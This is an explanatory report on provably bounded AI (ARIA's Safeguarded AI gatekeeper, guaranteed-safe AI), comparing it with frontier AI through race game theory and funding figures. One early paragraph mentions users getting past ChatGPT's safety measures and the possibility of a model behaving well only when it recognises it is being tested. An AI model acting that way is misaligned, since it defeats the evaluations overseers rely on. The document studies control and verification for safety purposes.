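# Can provably bounded AI compete with unconstrained frontier AI on usefulness, speed and investment?

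## What is a provably bounded AI system, and what does it compete with?

A provably bounded AI system, or bounded system for short, is one that its operators deploy only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that its behaviour, or the harm it causes, stays within a stated limit. The proof relies on a description of the system's surroundings. Familiar chatbots and software agents have no such proof. Their developers train them to behave well, test them before release and monitor them afterwards, but nobody can prove the limits of their behaviour. General-purpose AI of this sort counts as unconstrained, however carefully it is tested.

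Some researchers want the most powerful AI to run only inside bounded systems, at least for some years. That requires mathematics that does not fully exist yet, as well as customers and funders who will choose bounded systems while unconstrained ones are also on sale.

### Testing and proof

Suppose a controller works the inlet valve of a water tank ten metres deep. Once a minute it reads the water level. If the reading is 9.5 metres or less, it opens the valve for the next minute. Otherwise, it shuts the valve. The owner wants to know whether the tank can overflow.

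An engineer could run the controller for a month, or simulate ten thousand days of changing demand, and count the overflows. Even if there were none, an overflow could still happen under a pattern of demand that nobody tried.

Formal verification replaces the count with an argument that covers every case and that a computer can check step by step. Suppose the level starts below the brim, an open valve raises it by at most 0.2 metres a minute, a shut valve lets nothing in, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres. If the controller opens the valve, the true level is at most 9.6 metres, so a minute later it is at most 9.8. If the controller shuts the valve, the level does not rise. Either way, the level is still below the brim a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

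The proof requires the rule to allow for the worst sensor error and the fastest inflow it assumes, so the controller has to leave the top twenty centimetres of the tank unused. Even then, the tank can overflow if the water comes in faster than assumed. If a pressure surge pushes the inflow to half a metre a minute, for example, the level can rise from 9.6 to 10.1 metres and water runs over the side. The proof is still valid, because it only covers slower inflows.

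AI has far more untested cases than a tank. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, points out that an evaluation tests a model on a finite set of questions. Users will phrase their requests in other ways, or build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Red-teaming, in which skilled people look for unsafe outputs, also leaves cases untested and uses up scarce human time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper also raises a worse possibility, that a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

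Testing still has value. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same kind of road. But this inference depends on driving conditions staying the same, and other drivers may start to treat such cars more aggressively once they are used to them.

### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and their colleagues gave the name "guaranteed-safe AI" to a research programme that tries to apply the tank argument to AI. It has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment. For the tank, it consists of the assumptions about inflow, valve and sensor. The *specification* is a formal statement of what must or must not happen, such as "the level never exceeds ten metres". The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets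 the specification in the world model, either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For a tank, an engineer can write the world model and safety specification on a single page. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, one of the paper's examples, is harder because its world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Human behaviour is harder still. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and readable, and suggests instead that the world model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, with the verifier required to cover all of them. This accounts for uncertainty about what people will do, but it also makes proofs harder to find, because fewer useful actions are safe under every possible behaviour.

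Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software, but specifications are hard to get right when the task is open-ended. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" advice from a chatbot, and a measurable stand-in for harm tends to become a poor measure of actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

The verifier has a great advantage because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checking program. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, and may come from an AI system that nobody trusts, because a false proof will fail the check. Evidence that a program can check in this way is called a *proof certificate*.

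The certificate guarantees only that the system meets its specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, with one step a minute and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the guarantee for a full year is only about 59%. With a one-in-a-billion chance of error, it is above 99.9%. A long deployment therefore needs an extremely accurate world model or frequent renewal of the proof.

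Critics object that the real world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can dispute them. They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first reply is strong, but the second doesn't establish all that the programme needs, because human experts might be unable to audit a model that is good enough for an AI to plan with.

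### The gatekeeper workflow

Writing world models, specifications and proofs by hand takes rare skills and a great deal of time. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA was to hand most of the labour to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. He called the resulting workflow a gatekeeper. It goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier models work with human experts in some field, say electricity grids, to draft a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of both safety and success. The experts audit the drafts, so the modelling language has to be one that people can read.
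2. Developers adapt another copy of a frontier model into a controller for the task, using training methods that favour networks which are easy to verify. When the verifier finds a case in which the controller breaks the specification, that case goes back into the training data.
3. A further copy searches for a proof that the controller, acting in the world model, keeps the probability of harm under the agreed limit, and writes the result out as a certificate.
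4. A small proof checker, itself formally verified, goes through the certificate. The controller enters service only if the certificate passes.

The operators have to trust the audited world model, the specification and the checker, but not the frontier models that did the drafting and searching. Dalrymple was unsure whether full proofs would be feasible for neural networks, so the plan also allowed weaker certificates, including records of a randomised calculation that approaches the right answer as computing time grows.

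The plan also includes safeguards after deployment. If the main controller can no longer be shown to be safe, a less capable backup with stronger guarantees takes over. Monitoring also compares incoming data with the world model. For the tank, it would raise an alarm if the water rose faster than 0.2 metres a minute. Operators could also make the proof easier by limiting how long a controller runs before it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

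The programme aimed to demonstrate all this in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. ARIA has since changed course, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives the pace of frontier progress as one of two reasons.

### Where the idea comes from

In December 2022, Dalrymple published a first draft of the scheme, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, under his online name, "davidad". He proposed separating jobs that a single trained network often does at once: learning how the world works, planning, and acting in real time. People would state what they wanted in the world model's terms, and a plan would have to pass a formal check before the system acted on it. He listed the hypotheses the scheme depended on, including that a world model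 could be both accurate enough and understandable to humans. He expected that if any of them failed, the failure would show before deployment. He now thinks the ARIA plan has made the draft largely outdated.

The name and many of the high-level ideas came from Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford, according to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a plain-language account by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) compares a safe AI system to an organisation in which some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited pieces of the chosen plan under a budget and a deadline. One very capable model could fill several of these roles. The insistence on proof comes from Dalrymple, as Drexler's version relies on separation and oversight.

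*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a similar approach based on computer security. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it is safe to run. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted powerful hardware to run only programs with such proofs, and they wanted humans, with AI assistance, to keep control of the specification. They expected that the deployed program would generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models looked too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover the algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code. In ARIA's gatekeeper design, by contrast, the controller is still a neural network, trained with the aim of making it verifiable.

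### Why its authors care about competition

In his draft, davidad aimed to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which somebody might build and release an AI system capable of a global catastrophe. Until defences are good enough, developers would use superhuman AI only inside bounded systems. A single developer who refuses this restriction can keep selling unconstrained AI, take customers from those who accept it, and leave everyone exposed to the danger. In the game-theoretic model attached to the ARIA plan, cooperation therefore depends on how long the restriction lasts and on the *retained share*, the fraction of unconstrained AI's economic value that bounded systems deliver during that time.

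Dalrymple argued that safety does not matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives." Kolly and Segerie were sympathetic but thought the sacrifice might be too great. They estimated that the major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and possibly longer if the simulations required a lot of computation.

The strongest public alternatives in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. These frontier models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also find computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The gatekeeper workflow needs this same ability, so frontier models compete with bounded systems and are also the tool for building them.

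### Usefulness, speed and investment

Competition between the two takes place on three fronts, and a bounded system could do well on one while losing the others.

Usefulness depends on which tasks a system can do and how well. ARIA looked for early applications where the science is settled, the quantities are measurable, the outcome is predictable in principle, and unreliability is the current barrier to using AI. Power dispatch fits that description, but most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as drafting a letter, does not. In a comment on Kolly and Segerie's post, one reader who had reviewed the plan found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and considered a factory a minimal test of usefulness. If that is right, bounded systems can fill a niche but cannot replace general-purpose AI.

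Speed covers both how soon a bounded system arrives and how fast it improves afterwards. A certified controller that beats this year's frontier model may reach the market at the same time as next year's model. In a later review of the plan, one of that post's two authors still thought highly of it, but judged that it was "probably not going to happen in time" and complained that nobody had built even a toy prototype.

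The investment question is who funds the work and for how long. A product with paying customers can fund its own successor, whereas a research programme without them depends on grants and funders willing to wait. Funding also allows faster progress, which brings more useful products, so a lead in usefulness, speed or investment tends to spread to the other two.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly distinguished performance, cost and date, and explained how the winner depends on which of them matters most. If the first AI past some threshold improves so rapidly that its owner gains control of events, a rival that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system costs half as much and performs twice as well. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, the delay hardly matters and the better, cheaper system wins. Bounded systems have better prospects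 in the slow case because their builders have time to write the world models, though small differences in cost and performance also have more time to affect the outcome.

### Safety tax and verification overhead

The *safety tax* is the total disadvantage that a developer accepts by choosing the safer design. Many authors call it the "alignment tax", and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. *Verification overhead* is narrower. It covers only the extra resources and lost performance that come from doing the same task with a guarantee rather than without one. In the tank example, the overhead is the engineer's time plus the twenty centimetres of water that the controller never stores. If the owner also loses a customer because the verified controller arrived six months late, the safety tax includes both the overhead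 and that loss.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: worse performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. He proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing a safer model needs to match a less safe one, so a model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch suppliers.

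The tax can also be negative. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to unmodified models of similar size, since those were hard to steer. ARIA hoped proofs would do the same for controllers, so that a certified one would beat uncertified ones on ordinary performance as well as resilience. But a proof that a very rare event will not happen is harder for customers to notice than better instruction-following, which they see straight away. The proof's value to a buyer depends on what the event would cost and who would pay.

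Dalrymple and colleagues have another reason to expect the overhead to fall. A developer who relies on thorough testing has to repeat it for each new system, while a good specification and a scalable verification method would work for many systems, so each additional one would take little work to verify. The saving is largest when systems share an environment, because in a new domain someone has to write and audit a new world model before anything can be proved.

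## How much of unconstrained AI's value must a bounded system keep?

Dalrymple argues that rival developers would have reason to jointly accept a restriction to bounded systems if those systems could deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value and the restriction could end within 15 years. Both numbers come from a two-player game in an appendix to the ARIA plan. The share can be that small because the restriction is temporary and because each player expects a 50% chance that unconstrained AI ends in disaster. If the restriction were permanent, bounded systems would have to keep about half the value.

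### The game in the ARIA plan

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose a design without knowing the other's choice. A player who chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside bounded systems until the acute risk period is over, and makes full use of it afterwards. A player who chooses the mainstream design deploys unconstrained AI straight away. One of them wins the race. An accident scores 0 for both players, whoever causes it, and winning with unconstrained AI that works as intended scores 1. The scores in between depend on these quantities:

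- α₀ is the retained share while the restriction lasts.
- T is the length of the restriction in years.
- γ is the discount factor, the present value of a pound due in a year's time. Dalrymple used the US federal funds rate of the day, 5.33%, so γ = 1/1.0533, or about 0.95.
- The probability of an accident is 0.6% if the winner used the safe design and 50% if the winner used the mainstream one. The 50% is not an estimate from evidence. Dalrymple chose it as the "minimally confident" figure for an event with two possible outcomes.
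- A safe player has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival. Players with the same design have equal chances.
- β is the fraction of the winner's value that the loser keeps when the winner's AI is unconstrained, and Dalrymple set it at 10%. If the winner used the safe design, the loser keeps 99%, because he expects such a project to share its benefits.

The retained share applies only to the first T years. Discounting gives those years a weight of 1 − γᵀ and all later years a weight of γᵀ, so the overall value of the safe design, as a fraction of the mainstream design's, is

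α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Dalrymple works through a case he labels the reality after a successful programme, with a ten-year restriction and a retained share of 16.9% during that period. The first ten years carry 40.5% of the weight and the later years 59.5%, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. About 90% of this value comes after the restriction ends.

If both players choose the safe design, each can expect about 0.66, since the small accident risk and the loser's 1% hardly matter. If both choose the mainstream design, an accident leaves them with nothing half the time. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.1, so each can expect 0.275. If only one player chooses the mainstream design, that player wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. The few races that the safe player wins add another 0.03, for a total of about 0.5. The safe player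 can expect only 0.08.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by choosing the design it expects the rival to choose. The safe design yields 0.66 against a safe rival, where the mainstream design would yield 0.51. Against a mainstream rival, the mainstream design yields 0.28 and the safe design 0.08. Both all-safe and all-mainstream are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *deadlock*, both players would rather race than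 cooperate.

With a 50% accident risk, the game is a deadlock if α is below about 0.28, a prisoner's dilemma if it is between 0.28 and 0.51, and a stag hunt above that. The chart in Dalrymple's plan shows the perception at the time as 30 years of research and a 3% retained share, which gives an α of 0.23, a deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change the perception to 13 years and 6%, which gives an α of 0.54, a stag hunt. So the programme was meant to change developers' beliefs as well as what they could build.

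### How the required share depends on time

The appendix gives payoffs for only one case. The thresholds above, and those below without a named source, are new calculations from its formulas, not Dalrymple's figures.

All-safe is stable if a player with a safe rival cannot gain by switching to the mainstream design. With a 50% accident risk, the condition is 0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α, so α must be at least 0.505. If the restriction lasts 13 years, γᵀ alone is 0.509, so all-safe is stable even if bounded systems earn nothing in the meantime. A retained share of 5% extends the limit by about a year, to just over 14 years. Dalrymple's targets of 15 years and 5% give an α of 0.486, slightly below the threshold.

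The required share rises quickly if the restriction lasts longer or the players think an accident is less likely:

| Length of restriction | Share needed at 50% accident risk | At 25% risk | At 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 40% | 78% |
| 15 years | 9% | 55% | 83% |
| 20 years | 23% | 63% | 86% |
| 30 years | 37% | 69% | 89% |
| Permanent | 51% | 76% | 91% |

If the restriction is permanent, γᵀ falls to zero and α equals α₀, so later years no longer make up for the sacrifice. A project planned for ten years that keeps 16.9% of unconstrained AI's value can run to about 17 years before all-safe becomes unstable. If it takes longer, its builders would need to make bounded systems more useful.

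The result also depends on how patient the players are. The federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans, is much lower than the return investors usually want from a risky technology company. If the players discount the future at more than about 9.5% a year, Dalrymple's success case becomes a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula holds the yearly value of unconstrained AI constant. If that value grows, more of it comes after the restriction, so the players lose less by waiting. With growth of 3% a year, α in the success case rises from 0.66 to 0.83.

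This only works if the players catch up completely once the restriction ends. Years without unconstrained AI might leave them with less data, fewer customers or weaker models than they would otherwise have had. In the success case, they must reach and permanently keep at least 73% of the value they would have had without the restriction. A lasting lag would therefore do far more damage than a low retained share during the ten years. Dalrymple holds the retained share constant while frontier models improve, but this matters little because a ten-year restriction would still pass the test at 50% accident risk even if the share fell to zero.

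### How likely and how bad an accident must be

In the success case, all-safe is stable only if both players estimate the mainstream design's accident risk at more than about 34%. Few people who run AI companies have named a figure that high. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. At an accident risk of 10%, bounded systems would have to keep 78% of unconstrained AI's value even if the restriction lasted only ten years.

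The players must also agree about the risk. Suppose one puts the risk at 50% and the other at 10%. The less worried player expects about 0.89 from the mainstream design against a safe rival and 0.66 from cooperating, so the agreement fails no matter how worried the other player is.

Patience also makes a large difference. Dalrymple drew a second chart with a discount rate of 1%. As the accident risk rises on this chart, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of about 9%, and finally to a game with no conflict, where the safe design is best regardless of the rival's choice. A government that plans for decades might therefore accept a restriction that a company with the same beliefs would refuse.

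Dalrymple's scale also treats a year without income from AI as being as bad as a year after an accident. This fits a company that cares only about profit, but not a government or anyone who would rather live without AI than die because of it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that a disaster only ends both firms' profits, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

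The LessWrong post scores the outcomes differently. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. Winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and p is the probability of doom. A player who builds while the rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D), so pausing is then the better choice. That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. On this scale, bounded systems in Dalrymple's game need to keep almost none of unconstrained AI's value. With a 50% accident risk and doom as bad as winning is good, they need to keep only about 1% even if the restriction is permanent, compared with 51% on his own scale.

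One commenter on the post pointed out that fast progress might save a powerful individual from dying of old age, so that person could value winning very highly. More generally, the required share depends on whose losses count. It is large for someone who cares only about profit and close to zero for someone who fears extinction much more than lost income.

The appendix counts a mainstream player's payoff as zero if an accident happens, even if the player made profits for years beforehand. If an accident typically took ten years to happen, a profit-seeking player would already have earned about 40% of the total discounted value. In the success case, once the typical delay exceeds about seven years, such a player does better by defecting against a safe rival, even with a 50% accident risk. This objection doesn't apply to players who mainly fear the accident itself, but it can apply to shareholders,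 who can sell before a disaster.

Another problem is that the players have only two options. Suppose, for illustration, that better testing and monitoring cut the accident risk from 50% to 20% while keeping 90% of the value. Two players who both chose this option could expect about 0.72 each, more than the 0.66 from bounded systems. Ordinary safety work could therefore compete with a proof without reducing the risk as much. Dalrymple's success case also remains stable even if the safe design's accident risk is 24% instead of 0.6%, so his result hardly depends on the exact strength of the guarantee. The case for proof is strongest if ordinary safety work cannot reduce the risk much, or if nobody can tell whether it has.

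### How much the players must trust each other

Even when all-safe is stable, the players may not reach it. In the success case, a player gains about 0.15 by choosing the safe design if the rival does too, and loses nearly 0.2 if the rival doesn't. The safe design is therefore worth choosing only if the rival is at least 57% likely to choose it.

The retained share matters more for the trust players need than it does for stability. If the restriction lasts ten years and bounded systems earn nothing, a player must be 70% confident that its rival will cooperate before cooperating itself. A retained share of 28% lowers this threshold to 50%, and a share of 50% lowers it to 41%. Although a 5% share would satisfy Dalrymple's original condition, better bounded systems let players cooperate with less trust.

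Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong post quotes, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because a country only months behind might never recover. But how bad losing is affects how much trust is required, not whether all-safe is stable in the post's model or in Dalrymple's, since a player who cooperates with a safe rival isn't exposed to that loss. If losers kept 50% of the winner's value instead of 10%, the confidence needed in the success case would fall from 57% to 41%.

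Real competitors are also unequal, and there are more than two of them. Suppose one of two players would win 80% of races in which both build the mainstream design. That player needs 69% confidence that its rival will choose the safe design before doing so itself. The weaker player needs only 29%, because it has less to lose by giving up the race. With five equal developers, each needs about 87% confidence in every other one, assuming that a single mainstream rival is enough to spoil the agreement. This is a rough extension of a two-player game, but it suggests why good intentions alone would not sustain an agreement among many laboratories.

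*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a race between states to build superintelligence. It calls the race a trust dilemma, in which it is rational for each state to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is cooperating or racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier, concluding that a catastrophe that would harm everyone cancels out of the racers' decisions and so doesn't deter them. In Dalrymple's game, this holds against a mainstream rival, because one player's restraint barely reduces the chance of an accident. All-mainstream therefore remains stable until players put the risk at about 93%. Against a safe rival, defecting creates most of the risk, so the fear of an accident does discourage it.

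Trust depends partly on whether each side can see what the other does. Dalrymple's players choose once and cannot watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In the paper's model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and either can stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite level of risk. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

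They then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms might stop at once or race for ever. Faster monitoring can make things worse over part of this range, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

ARIA's plan partly addressed the monitoring problem. Dalrymple wanted the modelling and proof-checking tools to be open source so that rivals could check certificates from one another's systems. These checks would show that a particular system meets an agreed specification, but not that its owner has no unconstrained system running elsewhere, which is the kind of cheating that matters in the game. An agreement would therefore also need inspections, or some way of tracking the computers that run large models. ARIA has since come to think a consensus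 around gatekeepers is less likely.

### Races that unfold over time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the single choice with continuous decisions. Each firm can pause, develop at full speed or choose any speed in between. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than full-speed development. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that depends on the size of the gap.

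The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the average danger of racing. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Below a hazard of (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace together. Above (1 − g)a, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium. Between these boundaries, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace. In one of the paper's examples, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer a safe pace, but a leader whose rival always races earns less by slowing down briefly (0.3396) than by racing throughout (0.3448).

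In Dalrymple's game, verification research makes bounded systems more valuable or shortens the restriction. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress also widens the range of conditions in which firms can keep to a safe pace. If AI-written proofs let verification keep up with frontier models, that would count as an increase in g. But in the version of the model where the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing is still an equilibrium under some conditions, even when safety progresses almost as fast as full-speed development.

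Secrecy works in the opposite direction. If a rival sees a firm's new models only after a delay of L, the firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival reacts. At intermediate risk, a safe pace is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten this delay.

Whether real people would follow such reasoning is less certain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

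The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference, and unsafe moves were common even at 90%. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test a shared catastrophe. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that convincing developers of a high accident risk would be enough to make them act safely, because players often made unsafe moves after seeing a rival do so.

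### When a safe developer can win without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and can choose any safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team that chooses total safety loses one full point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with the points lost to safety.

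Each team also has a level of enmity, e, towards the others. At e = 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and complete hostility, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Teams can cut safety a little at a time, each responding to the others' cuts. A certificate with a fixed limit might prevent this, because a system either passes or fails, but competitors could still press for a looser limit.

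Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The case for monitoring still stands, because these teams choose once and learn about each other's skill, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn about each other's conduct and can respond to it. An agreement on bounded systems would need to reveal whether a laboratory is keeping to the rules, preferably without revealing how close it is to overtaking the others.

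*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Mergers and cautious publicly funded entrants can help under some conditions. Dalrymple's game fixes the number of competitors at two, so it cannot include either remedy.

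Under Armstrong's formula, every team chooses total safety without any agreement once μ reaches en. For two hostile teams, this means differences in skill must be able to change the score by at least twice as much as total safety lowers it. Reducing verification overhead is therefore an alternative to building trust, since a guarantee with little overhead is worth having even if the rival does without one.

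Dalrymple's game has a similar threshold for the chance that a safe player beats a mainstream rival. He put that chance at 5%. In his success case, if it rose to about 37%, the safe design would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so the game would no longer be a stag hunt. A developer of bounded systems would then not need a treaty or a way to inspect its competitors.

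## How do the budgets and staff of the two sides compare?

Frontier AI has thousands of times more funding than bounded systems. ARIA has committed £59m, about $79m, to its Safeguarded AI programme over three and a half years. Anthropic's operating costs reach that amount in about ten hours. The gap in staff is much smaller, because frontier companies spend heavily on computing.

The table converts pounds at $1.33, the rate implied by Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which gives £600m as $800m. The operating costs are this report's own calculations, made by adding each company's operating loss to its revenue.

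| Side | Recipient or spender | Amount | Kind of money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $79m | Committed | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 |
| Bounded, in part | ARIA's Scaling Trust | $66m | Committed | Open to applicants in late 2026 |
| Bounded, in part | LawZero | About $30m | Raised from donors | At launch, June 2025 |
| Machine-checked reasoning | Axiom, Harmonic and Pramaana Labs | At least $586m | Raised from investors | To June 2026 |
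| Frontier | Anthropic's revenue | $17bn | Earned | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Frontier | Anthropic's operating costs | About $17.6bn | Spent | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Frontier | Anthropic's future spending | About $895bn | Committed | As of November 2026 |
| Frontier | OpenAI's revenue | $10bn | Earned | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Frontier | OpenAI's operating costs, adjusted | About $20.9bn | Spent | Third quarter of 2026 |
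| Frontier | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $410bn | Spent | 2025 |
| Frontier | Capital spending by the same four | Up to $740bn | Planned | 2026 |

Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing that Fortune (November 2026) covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. Revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567m, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3bn, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, so the operating loss is a better guide to what it spends. The $895bn in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can only meet them if it keeps growing.

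OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in, based on figures in The Next Web (November 2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as share awards to staff, so total costs are probably higher. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, reported annualised revenue of about $50bn in late November, about the same as two months earlier.

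Amazon plans about $220bn of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205bn, Microsoft about $170bn and Meta up to $145bn (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, Fortune, October 2026). The 2025 total comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

### Public and philanthropic money for bounded systems

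In 2024, Dalrymple observed that very little research money went into quantitative safety guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety, because most people thought them impossible or impractical. ARIA's programme aims to change that. The agency's programmes cost between £10m and £100m each, and this one is of ordinary size.

ARIA has published amounts for several parts of the programme. In its second programme thesis, ARIA moved £18m from machine learning to the tools for writing and checking proofs. A 2024 call offered £3.4m to between two and six teams of social scientists, lawyers and economists to work out how the public should set safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk. ARIA planned another £1m for a later study of social effects. ARIA's *Funding* offers £20m for cybersecurity, with £2.5m to £3.5m for each of three to six teams that build security-critical software and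 prove its main security properties. If all of this comes out of the £59m, about £17m is left for the mathematical theory, the rest of the tooling and the earlier work on applications.

ARIA has not yet spent the full £59m. In May 2026 it had allocated all the tooling money but not all the money for applications. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, the agency takes cybersecurity proposals in quarterly batches, with the latest decisions due on 30 November 2026, and may make no awards in some quarters.

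The neighbouring Scaling Trust programme has £49.8m to help AI agents deal securely with one another. Only the part that funds research into replacing security tests with provable guarantees counts towards the bounded side's budget.

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, started with about $30m from philanthropic donors. It is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could block another AI's action if it estimated that the probability of harm was too high. This resembles ARIA's gatekeeper, but an estimate from a trained model is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Other donors fund AI-assisted mathematics. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) describes a philanthropic gift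 for research and doctoral training. The gift is not for AI safety, but it may lead to better provers and more people who can use them.

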